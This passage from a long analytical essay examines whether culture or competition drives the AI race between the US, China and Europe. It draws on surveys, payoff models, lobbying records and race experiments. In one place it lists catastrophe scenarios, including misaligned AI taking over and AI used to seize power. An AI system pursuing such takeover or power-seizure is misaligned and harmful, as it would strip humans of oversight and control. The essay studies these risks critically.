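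China finds it harder to attract foreign researchers. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers who worked on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher in China had moved in the other direction.

Yao wants to change the culture he returned to. At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, he said that China has many people who can improve on a proven idea but too few who will make very risky bets on an unproven one. EyeShenzhen (2026) reports this as one of three main challenges he identified, along with chips and the market for business software. Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen team agreed at the summit that Americans are bolder, according to ChinaTalk's translation of the event, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. He gave the example of early electric cars, which wealthy Americans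 kept funding despite leaking roofs and fatal accidents.

Both men were talking about risks to money and careers. A company can avoid such risks and still be careless about safety, for instance by copying a proven American method and releasing the result with few tests. More of Yao's kind of boldness might make Tencent's research more original without making its launches hastier.

### What researchers believe

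Chinese and American researchers also seem to talk about AI differently. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, an American who builds open models describes visiting most of the leading Chinese laboratories in spring 2026. Many of the core contributors were still students. They were eager to do unglamorous work that improved the final model, and less interested in personal fame than their American counterparts. When he asked about the social risks of AI, few had developed opinions, and some seemed puzzled by the question. He first attributed this to humility, but later corrected the post to say that they had grown up in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should change.

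He also found more mutual respect between laboratories than in America, which in the race model would mean lower enmity. But a reader who said they worked at one of the laboratories replied that tribalism was real and that people had probably hidden it from him. The reader also doubted that an engineering culture alone could handle superintelligence responsibly. Both accounts are weak evidence, because the comment was anonymous and his impressions came from a short tour on which the hosts knew he was a blogger.

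In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers more systematically about an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one until progress no longer needs people. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and non-profits. They found participants through published papers, conference workshops and personal contacts.

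Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Participants with experience of other countries said people there were much less concerned. A professor from China said that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, don't think an intelligence explosion is possible, and that Chinese AI companies are "very application oriented" and just want to make some money. Several participants with European perspectives, particularly those from Germany and the United Kingdom, reported similar scepticism. One doctoral student spoke of "Silicon Valley's completely different mindset".

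Field and colleagues say that limited data makes these international comparisons speculative. The sample was not random, only 14% of those invited took part, and one author developed the interview categories alone. The study also counts only five companies as frontier, all American or American-owned, so nobody in the sample spoke as a current employee of DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral.

A further problem is that both remarks about China and Silicon Valley came from academics. The clearest division in the study is between academics, who were often sceptical of an intelligence explosion, and frontier company staff, who discussed it regularly with their managers' encouragement. One participant said that academics who raised the subject risked looking like crackpots. A professor who knows China mainly through universities and social media may therefore be describing a difference between workplaces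 rather than between countries. To find out, someone would have to interview people who do the same job at Chinese and American companies.

If the scepticism is real and widespread, the race model implies that it could make Chinese companies more willing to cut corners, even though they would think less is at stake. Someone who does not believe in an intelligence explosion expects both a smaller prize and a smaller disaster. In the earlier example, a company that feared a disaster much more than losing had an enmity of only 0.2. A sceptical company might see an ordinary market, with winning worth 3, losing worth 1 and the worst accident worth 0. Its enmity would be 0.67, because losing the market is most of what it has to fear.

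### Chips, money and open models

Chinese companies also have fewer advanced chips, because the United States restricts their export. At the January summit, Lin estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. He said American companies could put much of their computing power into research on the next generation of models, while Alibaba used most of its own to serve existing customers.

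A shortage of chips could explain Chinese companies' interest in efficiency, even if culture played no part. Interconnects reported that researchers were desperate for more Nvidia chips and would obviously buy them if they could. Lin thought companies with plenty of chips have little incentive to design their software and hardware together so carefully. According to Graylin and colleagues, people in the industry rate the accelerators made by Huawei, China's main chip designer, about two generations behind the best. Frontier training still depends largely on foreign chips that companies access through partners abroad.

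A shortage of chips may also make testing harder. If a set of safety tests takes 1% of an American company's computing power, the same tests would take 10% at a company with a tenth as much, and all of it at a company with a hundredth. The real share would be smaller, because smaller models take less computing power to test. Several people at the Shanghai conference argued that American restrictions make Chinese laboratories more likely to cut corners. They have an obvious interest in saying so, since they want the chips, and nothing would oblige them to use new ones for safety.

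Chinese companies also have less money to spend. Alibaba promised in early 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan on computing over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year. Brookings puts the 2026 plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion in total, an average per company of more than nine times Alibaba's annual figure. ChinaTalk's sceptic added that money and chips were not the only constraints. He or she said China had gained over a million AI chips in 2024, but they were spread across small clusters, and no investor believed in AGI enough to bring them together. DeepSeek's fundraising has weakened this argument. Once investors were willing to fund it, the company planned to expand its computing capacity, as an American competitor would.

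Companies also have commercial reasons to give models away. Interconnects reports that open release brings useful criticism from outside developers, which helps companies like the delivery service Meituan improve the models behind their own products. Graylin and colleagues add that Chinese customers pay little for text-based AI, so laboratories look for growth abroad, where open models attract users. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and the popular chatbot Doubao, keeps its best models closed. Alibaba has also kept some closed, which laboratory leaders described as a business decision. In the West, Meta and Mistral have published weights while trying to catch up with competitors that did not. Openness therefore seems more closely linked to a company's position as a challenger than to its being Chinese.

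Open release can affect the race whatever its motive. It helps other developers catch up, which makes a lead worth less. Published weights also cannot be recalled, so a developer that planned to release them would need to test more thoroughly than one that could switch its model off. Most companies that publish weights have low safety scores, which gives little reason to think that they test more thoroughly.

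Government rules explain some of what Chinese laboratories test for. Graylin and colleagues report that developers generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority. The authorities have mostly taken safety to mean controlling information, such as keeping chatbots away from forbidden political subjects. Paul Triolo, one of the conference observers, sees this changing. The state-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory has built a large testing system, although there is little public evidence that it can demand access to a company's model before launch.

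A company that tests only what the law requires has few voluntary precautions to drop under competitive pressure. An American company that cuts half of a large testing programme to beat a competitor could be racing much harder than that company and still be safer overall.

### Involution

Chinese commentators call destructive competition *neijuan*, or "involution". The anthropologist Clifford Geertz used the English term in 1963 to describe rice farming in colonial Java, where more and more people worked the same fields without becoming better off. *Neijuan* became popular in China around 2020 among students and office workers who felt trapped in a contest where everybody worked harder without getting ahead. A familiar example is the "996" week, which means working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week.

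*Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) applies the idea to AI companies. In May 2024, ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later, DeepSeek announced a permanent 75% price cut for its V4-Pro model. Companies also offer millions to hire researchers away from one another, and more than thirty provincial governments fund the companies they favour.

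A simple example shows why companies keep cutting prices. Two companies split a market of 100 customers evenly. Each charges 10 per customer and has costs of 6, so each makes a profit of 200. If one drops its price to 9 and wins every customer, it makes 300. Its competitor then matches the price, the market splits again, and each makes 150. A further cut to 8 is tempting for the same reason, but once it is matched, each company makes 100, half its original profit, with the same number of customers as before.

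Involution explains some of the haste in China better than national character does. It is also evidence against the idea that the state directs the race. Lin counts 5,100 AI firms and argues that market forces drive China's AI as much as government does. Interconnects found plenty of government help but no hint that top officials influenced technical decisions. Even local officials compete with one another. Anhui's AI plan cites competition between regions as the reason for its investment, and superiors judge regional leaders on jobs, growth, innovation and stability.

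The number of competitors could also matter. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three leading American frontier companies and dozens of Chinese contenders. In *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, Osawa compares the Chinese newcomers to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all deciding to build language models from scratch. In the race model, each extra contender of similar strength makes everyone less careful. Price wars also use up profits that could have paid for testing. But many of these Chinese companies are far from the frontier, and some may give up. In the disputed transcript, Liang predicts only three or four serious competitors will remain.

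China's government has been trying to stop involution since 2024. That July, the Politburo called for action against "involution-style" competition, and in December the annual conference that sets economic policy promised a comprehensive campaign. A revised competition law, in force since October 2025, bans online platforms from forcing merchants to sell below cost. Officials have also summoned carmakers and solar manufacturers to press them to end their price wars.

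This campaign has not ended price-cutting in AI, since DeepSeek's 75% cut came more than a year into it. Local governments also still fund the rivals whose competition Beijing complains about, and the campaign concerns prices and surplus production, not safety. Still, it shows that Beijing does not regard faster competition as good in itself, even in industries it wants to lead.

### Do national values predict corporate risk-taking?

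Psychologists and management researchers have tried to measure national culture directly. The best-known attempt is by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, who analysed about 117,000 questionnaires that the computer company IBM had collected from its staff around the world between 1967 and 1973. He scored each country on four dimensions:

- *Individualism* is how far people see themselves as independent of a group.
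- *Uncertainty avoidance* is how uncomfortable ambiguous or unfamiliar situations make them.
- *Power distance* is how readily people with little power accept that others have more.
- *Masculinity*, in Hofstede's now dated label, is how much a society prizes achievement and competition over care and quality of life.

He later added long-term orientation and indulgence.

In *How Does Culture Influence Corporate Risk-Taking?*, Li, Griffin, Yue and Zhao (2013) used data on individual firms from 35 countries to test whether cultural values predict how much risk companies take. Companies took more risk in individualistic countries and less in countries with high uncertainty avoidance. They also took less risk in countries that scored high on harmony, psychologist Shalom Schwartz's measure of how much people value fitting into the world instead of changing it. Li and colleagues proposed that culture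 affects risk-taking both through managers' own decisions and through a country's laws and institutions.

All firms in a country share the same score for each cultural value, so a thousand American firms still provide only one score for estimating the effect of individualism. The study therefore used a hierarchical model, which separates differences between firms from differences between countries. This avoids counting each firm as a separate test of national culture, but it leaves only 35 countries to compare. Those countries also differ in wealth, law and banking, and statistical controls may not fully account for these differences.

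Applied to AI, the findings give confusing predictions. These are Hofstede's traditional scores, mostly on a scale from 0 to 100, next to the AI Safety Index scores from July 2026:

| Country | Individualism | Uncertainty avoidance | Safety scores of its companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 91 | 46 | Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Meta 1.32, xAI 0.65 |
| China | 20 | 30 | Z.ai 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87, DeepSeek 0.47 |
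| France | 71 | 86 | Mistral 0.33 |

China is less individualist than America, which predicts less corporate risk-taking, but it also has lower uncertainty avoidance, which predicts more. France's very high uncertainty avoidance suggests that its companies would be unusually cautious, yet the only French company in the index ranked last. Research on corporate risk-taking also mostly concerns risks to a company's own earnings rather than to other people's safety.

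The management scholar Brendan McSweeney attacked Hofstede's method in a 2002 article, calling it "a triumph of faith" and "a failure of analysis". Some samples were tiny, with only 37 employees in the first survey in Pakistan and 58 in the only one in Singapore. All respondents worked for IBM, so Hofstede had to assume that the company's culture was the same everywhere and that any remaining differences were national. McSweeney thought this implausible because one company can contain many cultures. He also objected to treating a national average as a force that acts on everyone in the country.

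Hofstede replied that using one employer was a strength, because it let him compare people with similar jobs, and that later surveys had confirmed his results. This is a fair answer to the complaint that IBM staff are untypical, as long as they are untypical in the same way in each country, but it does little to address the objection about averages. The data are also old, which is a problem when studying a laboratory full of people in their twenties. The IBM surveys did not cover mainland China, so China's scores are later estimates.

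Even a sound national average would be a poor guide to any one company. If national values explained 5% of the differences in risk-taking between firms, that could be a real and interesting effect across thousands of firms, but knowing China's score would barely improve a guess about DeepSeek. The safety scores also vary widely within one country. The four American companies in the table average 1.73 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of about one point, while Anthropic and xAI, both in California when the index came out, are two points apart.

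### Mistral and Europe's rules

Mistral is the clearest example of why a company shouldn't be judged by its country. The European Union has some of the strictest AI rules in the world. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. In 2025, Mistral signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which explains how to meet these duties, while Meta refused to sign. A year later, Meta's score on the safety index was four times Mistral's.

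Timing may be part of the explanation. The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2026, two months after the index's evidence cutoff. Mistral also did not return the survey, which lowers a company's score. Mistral's next score could therefore be a better test of whether European law makes it more careful.

Mistral's leaders are another part of the explanation. Its three founders came from DeepMind and Meta, so they learned to build AI inside American-owned companies. The chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that talk of AGI was about creating God, and that he was an atheist. This sounds like the European scepticism that Field and colleagues heard about, but Mistral has published few precautions.

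Mistral has also resisted European rules. In 2023 it lobbied, with the French government's support, against strict duties for developers of general-purpose models. In July 2025 Mensch joined other European executives in asking the EU to postpone parts of its AI law for two years, arguing that complicated rules would hold Europe back in global competition. A small company with much richer American rivals has good commercial reasons to say this wherever it is based. The French government had a reason to listen, because Mistral was France's best hope for a frontier company.

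This evidence does not prove that Mistral races hard. The company may test little because its models are less capable than the leaders', because it has less money, or because its founders see little danger. Regulators and others would miss these possibilities by assuming that a French company must be cautious or that DeepSeek must be reckless because it is Chinese.

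## Does believing in a race create one?

An American official who assumes that China must be racing to AGI may be wrong. But if that assumption leads the United States to speed up, it gives China more reason to race.

### How a mistaken belief can come true

The process has four steps, which work for companies as well as governments:

1. One side sees a rival do something ambiguous, such as building data centres, and concludes that the rival is racing.
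2. It speeds up, giving up some caution to do so.
3. The rival may have wanted the data centres for something else, but it now faces a competitor in a hurry, so it speeds up too.
4. The first side sees this and concludes that it was right all along.

The last step makes the original mistake hard to discover, because by then the evidence of a race is genuine.

A popular story about a race matters most in the first step, because it changes what people infer from the same facts. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that China is racing, and China then announces a huge data-centre programme, which a racing country would do 90% of the time. If the official thinks a country that only wanted AI for its factories would do the same 45% of the time, then under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the official should raise the estimate to 46%. If the official has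 come to believe that hardly anyone builds data centres except to race, and so puts the 45% figure at 10% instead, the estimate rises to 79%.

Whether the official should then want to speed up depends on the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the payoffs as advocates of racing see them. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, in which each side does better by racing, whatever it believes its rival will do.

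Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma, meaning that each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, they argue, racing for it would make war between great powers more likely. They add that racing would raise the risk of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy.

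Adding a risk of disaster to the payoffs shows how one game turns into the other. Assume that a disaster is worth 0 to both sides and can happen only if somebody races:

| Chance of disaster | Value of racing alone | Value if both race | How sure a side must be that its rival will hold back before it does too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 2 | No amount is enough |
| 30% | 2.8 | 1.4 | 87.5% |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% |

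At a 50% risk, the official who sees a 46% chance that China will race should hold back, and the one who sees a 79% chance should speed up. Below a 25% risk, both should race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that only the order of their payoffs means much, so the thresholds are only illustrative. Still, the thresholds suggest that a race story most influences people who take the danger seriously, since people who think racing is safe don't need one to start racing.

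### Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, warned about race rhetoric in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), almost five years before ChatGPT. They assessed the risks of the rhetoric as well as those of an actual race, such as cutting corners on safety and governance or making conflict more likely. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that might encourage cooperation. They thought the rhetoric had some basis, because companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals.

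Defence analysts had a similar worry about weapons. An article promoted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2019) argued that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would make everyone deploy unsafe AI systems, not that the country would fall behind. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre denied that there was an AI arms race but warned that believing in one could lead competitors to skimp on testing.

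The story can also do harm before anyone speeds up, by weakening the people who argue for caution. When the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai. The plan's opening line describes the United States as being in a race for global dominance in AI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Chinese participant at the conference said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one secondhand remark, but it is what we would expect to hear from inside the rival country at the third step of the process.

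### Who built the story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He calls the story of a race towards a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else, a "dangerous fiction" that could fulfil itself. He summed up his view of who is racing in the headline of a magazine article, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), he calls it plausible that a leader could at some point make its advantage permanent, but he objects to people who describe China and the US as already racing for it.

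In the Transformer article, one of his co-authors traces the story mainly to American technology companies, defence contractors, investors and policy researchers. Several of them gained from it. Scale AI, which prepares AI training data, warned Congress about Chinese spending and won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival" was at stake, then started a hedge fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

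People who profit from the race story may still believe it, since anyone who expected a race would also bet on it. The story also had some basis in fact, because in 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Some critics of the story have interests of their own. Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese institute, argues that talk of an "AI race" makes the United States and China trust each other even less, but China would also benefit if Washington relaxed its restrictions. Knowing who spread the story helps explain why it is popular, but it doesn't show whether the story is true.

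### How companies use the race in lobbying

American companies and their allies have cited competition with China in support of many different requests:

| Date | Who | What they said about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Altman, to US intelligence officials | It had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding |
| 2018 | Zuckerberg, to the Senate | Its companies would pull ahead if America restricted facial recognition | Fewer limits on new technology |
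| 2024 | A campaign website that the investors Andreessen Horowitz paid for | A California bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of a bill requiring safety tests before release |
| March 2025 | OpenAI, to the White House | Its ruling party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" | Faster data-centre building and looser copyright rules |
| 2025 | The American Edge Project, which Meta funds | State laws would give it a chance to "surge ahead" | No patchwork of state AI laws |

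An official who heard Altman's pitch in 2017 later concluded that it was just a sales pitch. OpenAI's 2025 submission mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls the underlying idea the "Regulation Sacrifice", the claim that a country must give up safety oversight to win. In the same month as OpenAI's submission, Google told the White House that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition". The Action Plan that followed in July called for removing regulatory barriers and discouraging state rules, and declared it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race".

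The government may not have needed the companies' lobbying to persuade it. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, two months before the companies sent in their proposals. DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day he revoked the order, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to do so. R1 can hardly have prompted a decision made on the day it came out, so in this case the new evidence of a race served to justify the policy afterwards.

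Companies that agree there is a race also draw opposite conclusions from it. Anthropic says America must stay ahead and therefore wants tighter controls on chip exports. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. People can honestly disagree about how to win, but each company uses the race to support a policy it already wanted, so believing in the race probably isn't why it wanted that policy.

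Arguments that invoke the AI race do not always succeed either. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation after supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. The Senate then removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The California bill failed, but the governor's main stated objection was that it covered only the largest models.

Executives present the same idea to investors. In a pitch quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". An investor who believes this has reason to fund faster development now. The same belief may also make staff more willing to accept haste, as Coxon's account of Anthropic suggests.

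AI Impacts, a research group, objects that even if many people are building AI quickly, speed may not be in their interest, just as chess players do not turn an event into a tournament by playing as if it were one. It argues that calling the situation a race lets companies justify serious harm to others and discourages them from trying to coordinate, because they assume nobody else would stop.

### What if the race is real?

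The best reply is that a government cannot safely assume its rival is holding back. Transformer relies heavily on the absence of AGI from China's AI+ plan, but a government that meant to surprise its rivals would also leave it out. Chinese policy can also be read in more than one way, and company leaders such as Liang say openly that they want AGI. In the earlier table, when racing carries a 30% chance of disaster, a government should hold back only if it is at least 87.5% sure that its rival will. Few people outside Beijing could be that confident. Both sides might therefore race out of doubt alone, even if neither believed the other was probably racing and both would be better off if both stopped.

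American and Chinese systems are also close in capability. Abiri reports that the performance gap shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index as finding that American companies still had a narrow lead. Abiri takes the shrinking gap as evidence that no lead lasts long enough to justify giving up safety. An advocate of racing could answer that a small gap leaves no time to react if China changes its mind.

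Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, say the case for it rests on four assumptions: AGI is possible soon, whoever controls it first will be able to dominate others, a nation's security depends on who controls it first, and somebody else is racing or will be. The assumption about dominance usually relies on an intelligence explosion, which could turn even a small lead into a large one. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. Amodei hopes democracies could turn such a lead into a lasting advantage and then offer other countries a share of the benefits.

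Advocates can add that AGI's medical and economic benefits would arrive sooner, and that safety researchers need advanced models to study. In Perry World House's collection of expert papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps makes the more unusual argument that going faster could stabilize relations between states, because the uncertain period before AGI may be dangerous.

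Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first accept the four assumptions and argue that racing is still a bad choice. They list five kinds of catastrophe:

- AI with the wrong goals takes over.
- Someone uses obedient AI to seize power.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- A series of smaller disruptions brings society down.
- People gradually hand control to machines.

These risks depend on different assumptions, so doubting one gives little reason to doubt the others. If they were independent and racing made each one 6% likely, the chance of at least one would be 27%, just enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma in the earlier example into a trust dilemma.

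They then question the second and fourth assumptions. A winner might not be able to dominate everyone else. Racing could make sense against a rival that was certain to race, but nobody can be certain of this, and a country's own conduct affects what its rival does. They recommend cooperation, and perhaps carefully designed deterrence, so that holding back doesn't require blind trust in China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, partly because China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

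A policy of restraint needs some way to notice if China changes course. Transformer points out that Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI on the American model would require. Pooling would be harder to hide than an intention, so watching for it could give Washington some warning. That warning would be less useful if a lead became decisive quickly.

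The argument against racing is weaker for companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors whether or not anyone calls it a race. But a company can still misjudge how urgent the competition is, as Altman may have done when a rumour about Anthropic led him to rush the release of ChatGPT.

### Does race language change what people do?

If believing in a race only justifies what people already wanted to do, they should act the same way without that belief. The most useful evidence would therefore come from people who acted against their own interests because they believed in a race, or who learned that their rival was not racing. The American chip controls of October 2022 are an example of the first. American companies lost sales in a large market, so lobbying for profit cannot easily explain the controls. Transformer attributes them partly to officials and researchers who feared that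 whichever country reached AGI first would dominate permanently.

The atomic bomb is an example of the second kind. A race that starts from a false belief can apparently continue after the belief is corrected. The United States began building the bomb because it feared that Germany would. By late 1944, American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the project continued. Only one of its scientists, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for that reason. By then the project had money, momentum and a war with Japan to justify it.

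Experiments can separate language from interests more cleanly, by giving different messages to randomly chosen people. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, researchers told every respondent in an American survey that leading analysts thought an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read a short news article with one of three messages:

- a national security official urging heavy investment to stay ahead of China
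- Elon Musk warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war
- Stephen Hawking giving the same warning and appealing to common humanity

Respondents then rated two policies, investing more in military AI and working hard to cooperate with China. Neither the official's call to stay ahead nor Hawking's appeal had much effect on either rating. Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. But the researchers had told everyone about the arms race, including the people who read no article, so the experiment cannot show how people respond when they first hear about it.

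Another experiment involved real policymakers. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information and others only described the think tank. The emails also stressed either technological competition or ethics. The researchers describe two of the stories in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). One was about growing competition between the United States and China, and the other was about a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

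The researchers counted how many offices clicked on a link, or registered for or attended a webinar. Compared with the plain description, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%. These are relative increases, so if 5% of offices had responded to the plain email, 6.7% would have responded to a story. Messages about competition were no more engaging than messages about ethics, which suggests that talk of a race has no special influence on legislators. But clicking on a link is very different from voting against a safety law, and the experiment took place in late 2021, before ChatGPT made AI a prominent political issue.

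Messages about a threat from China can change opinions in other areas. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* tested such messages in a survey experiment and found that foreign policy preferences shifted in parallel, whoever delivered the message. Some evidence also suggests that people respond in kind. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) found that Chinese citizens became less supportive of trade after learning about American protectionism, and parallel experiments on technology cooperation produced the same result. This fits the third step of the process, but Chinese citizens do not set their country's AI policy, and wanting less cooperation does not mean wanting fewer safety tests.

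Opinion polls also show how much wording matters, because people seem less keen on winning the race when the question mentions a tradeoff. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a race for dominance. But when voters had to choose in April 2026, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

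Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing how race language affects the people who decide when an AI company releases a model. These decision-makers know far more about their rivals than voters or state legislators do, which might make them harder to influence. They also hear about those rivals every day, often from colleagues whose shares are worth more if the company stays ahead.

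## How much is left for culture once competition is accounted for?

People who think competition drives the race can answer the evidence about founders, staff and nations by arguing that different people in the same position would act alike. On this view, if Altman and Amodei had swapped jobs in 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic would look much as they do now. People who hold this view can accept that the two companies have different cultures, but they would expect the differences to disappear whenever caution might make a company lose its place in the race.

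### A race between strangers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is the most direct test of how people behave in such a position. In it, Fernández Domingos and Han studied 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company, and in every round both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe move took a company one step forward, and an Unsafe move took it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe.

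From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the player's share of Unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had played Unsafe in half the rounds therefore had a 30% chance of ending with nothing.

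Even in the 90% group, a player could gain by taking a small risk. Two players who chose Safe for nine rounds would tie and get 59 points each. If one of them had played Unsafe once, that player would have won with 110.4 points, or about 99 on average after accounting for a 10% chance of a setback.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely if the maximum risk was higher or if they disliked gambling. But players chose Unsafe about as often in the 60% group as in the 90% group, and their answers to a standard test of risk preference did not predict their moves.

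The opponent's last move did predict whether a player chose Unsafe. Its coefficient was between 0.61 and 0.64 in the fullest versions of the analysis, so the odds of an Unsafe reply were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after the opponent played Unsafe as after the opponent played Safe. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the opponent played Safe would have about a 65% chance after the opponent played Unsafe. These figures apply to players who had just played Safe themselves and were level with their opponent.

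The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the leader was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant when the analysis included each player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). When a player had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates suggest that leaders were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again.

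The findings about opponents and race position were also exploratory. The researchers looked for them after their planned tests had failed, which makes a chance result more likely, so someone needs to repeat the experiment with these predictions fixed beforehand. Because every player had a rival throughout, the experiment shows how people respond to a rival's moves, but not how much safer they would have been without a rival.

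The players were not executives either. They could not lose a company, nobody could object to their moves, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

### What the experiment leaves for culture

The experiment did not find an effect of risk preference, but risk preference is only a small part of what culture might change. It did not measure whether players hated their opponents, thought winning would change the world, or belonged to a group that punished bad news, so it provides little evidence about the effects of those factors.

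Players' own dispositions also affected their choices. People who chose Unsafe in the first round, before their opponent had done anything, tended to choose it more often later, though this link became borderline in the fullest analysis. The researchers also note that their measures leave much of the variation between moves unexplained. Some of that variation is probably noise, but some could reflect habits.

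Copying can make a small initial difference last. If two players start with Safe and then copy each other's last move, they will play Safe for the whole game. Two others who follow the same rule but start with Unsafe will play Unsafe throughout. An observer who arrived in the fifth round would see all four players copying their rivals, and could easily miss that the difference between the pairs came from their first moves.

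Incentives still affect which habits survive. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which players gradually adopt whatever strategy earns the most. With strong selection, always playing Unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10%. Starting Unsafe and then copying the opponent did best at 60%, and starting Safe and then copying did best at 90%.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

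Role-playing gives people more freedom than a choice between two moves. In the strategy game Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build AI that would transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the three lead facilitators learned from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024, almost 200 hours in total.

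The companies generally ended up racing. Their players stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority among themselves. Cooperation usually needed a government to impose it. Even teams that had agreed to slow down and focus on safety struggled to trust one another, and deception was common.

This fits the idea that the position matters more than the person, but the game was bound to favour that conclusion. Its designers wanted to make people aware of catastrophic risks and built it around race-like conditions. Players may also have done what they imagine companies do, so their behaviour could reflect the popular story about AI companies more than the pressures of the role. The facilitators also drew on their own experience, and the finding about companies is reported without a count of the games behind it.

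Players didn't fully adopt their roles either. The facilitators noticed that even American participants had trouble switching quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

### What a rival can hide

Economic models can remove personality altogether. Fudenberg and Koh gave their two firms nothing but profits to care about, and still found a range of risks in which the firms might either race or pace themselves. The limits of that range depend on three numbers:

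- α is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability.
- β is how fast its profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows.
- g is how fast safety knowledge advances, as a fraction of the top speed of AI development.

Firms cannot sustain a steady shared pace if the rate of disaster from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), and they cannot sustain constant racing if it is above (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these limits are 0.5 and 1. The range between them is (1 − g)β wide, so expectations have the most room to decide the outcome where a rival's progress most reduces a firm's profits.

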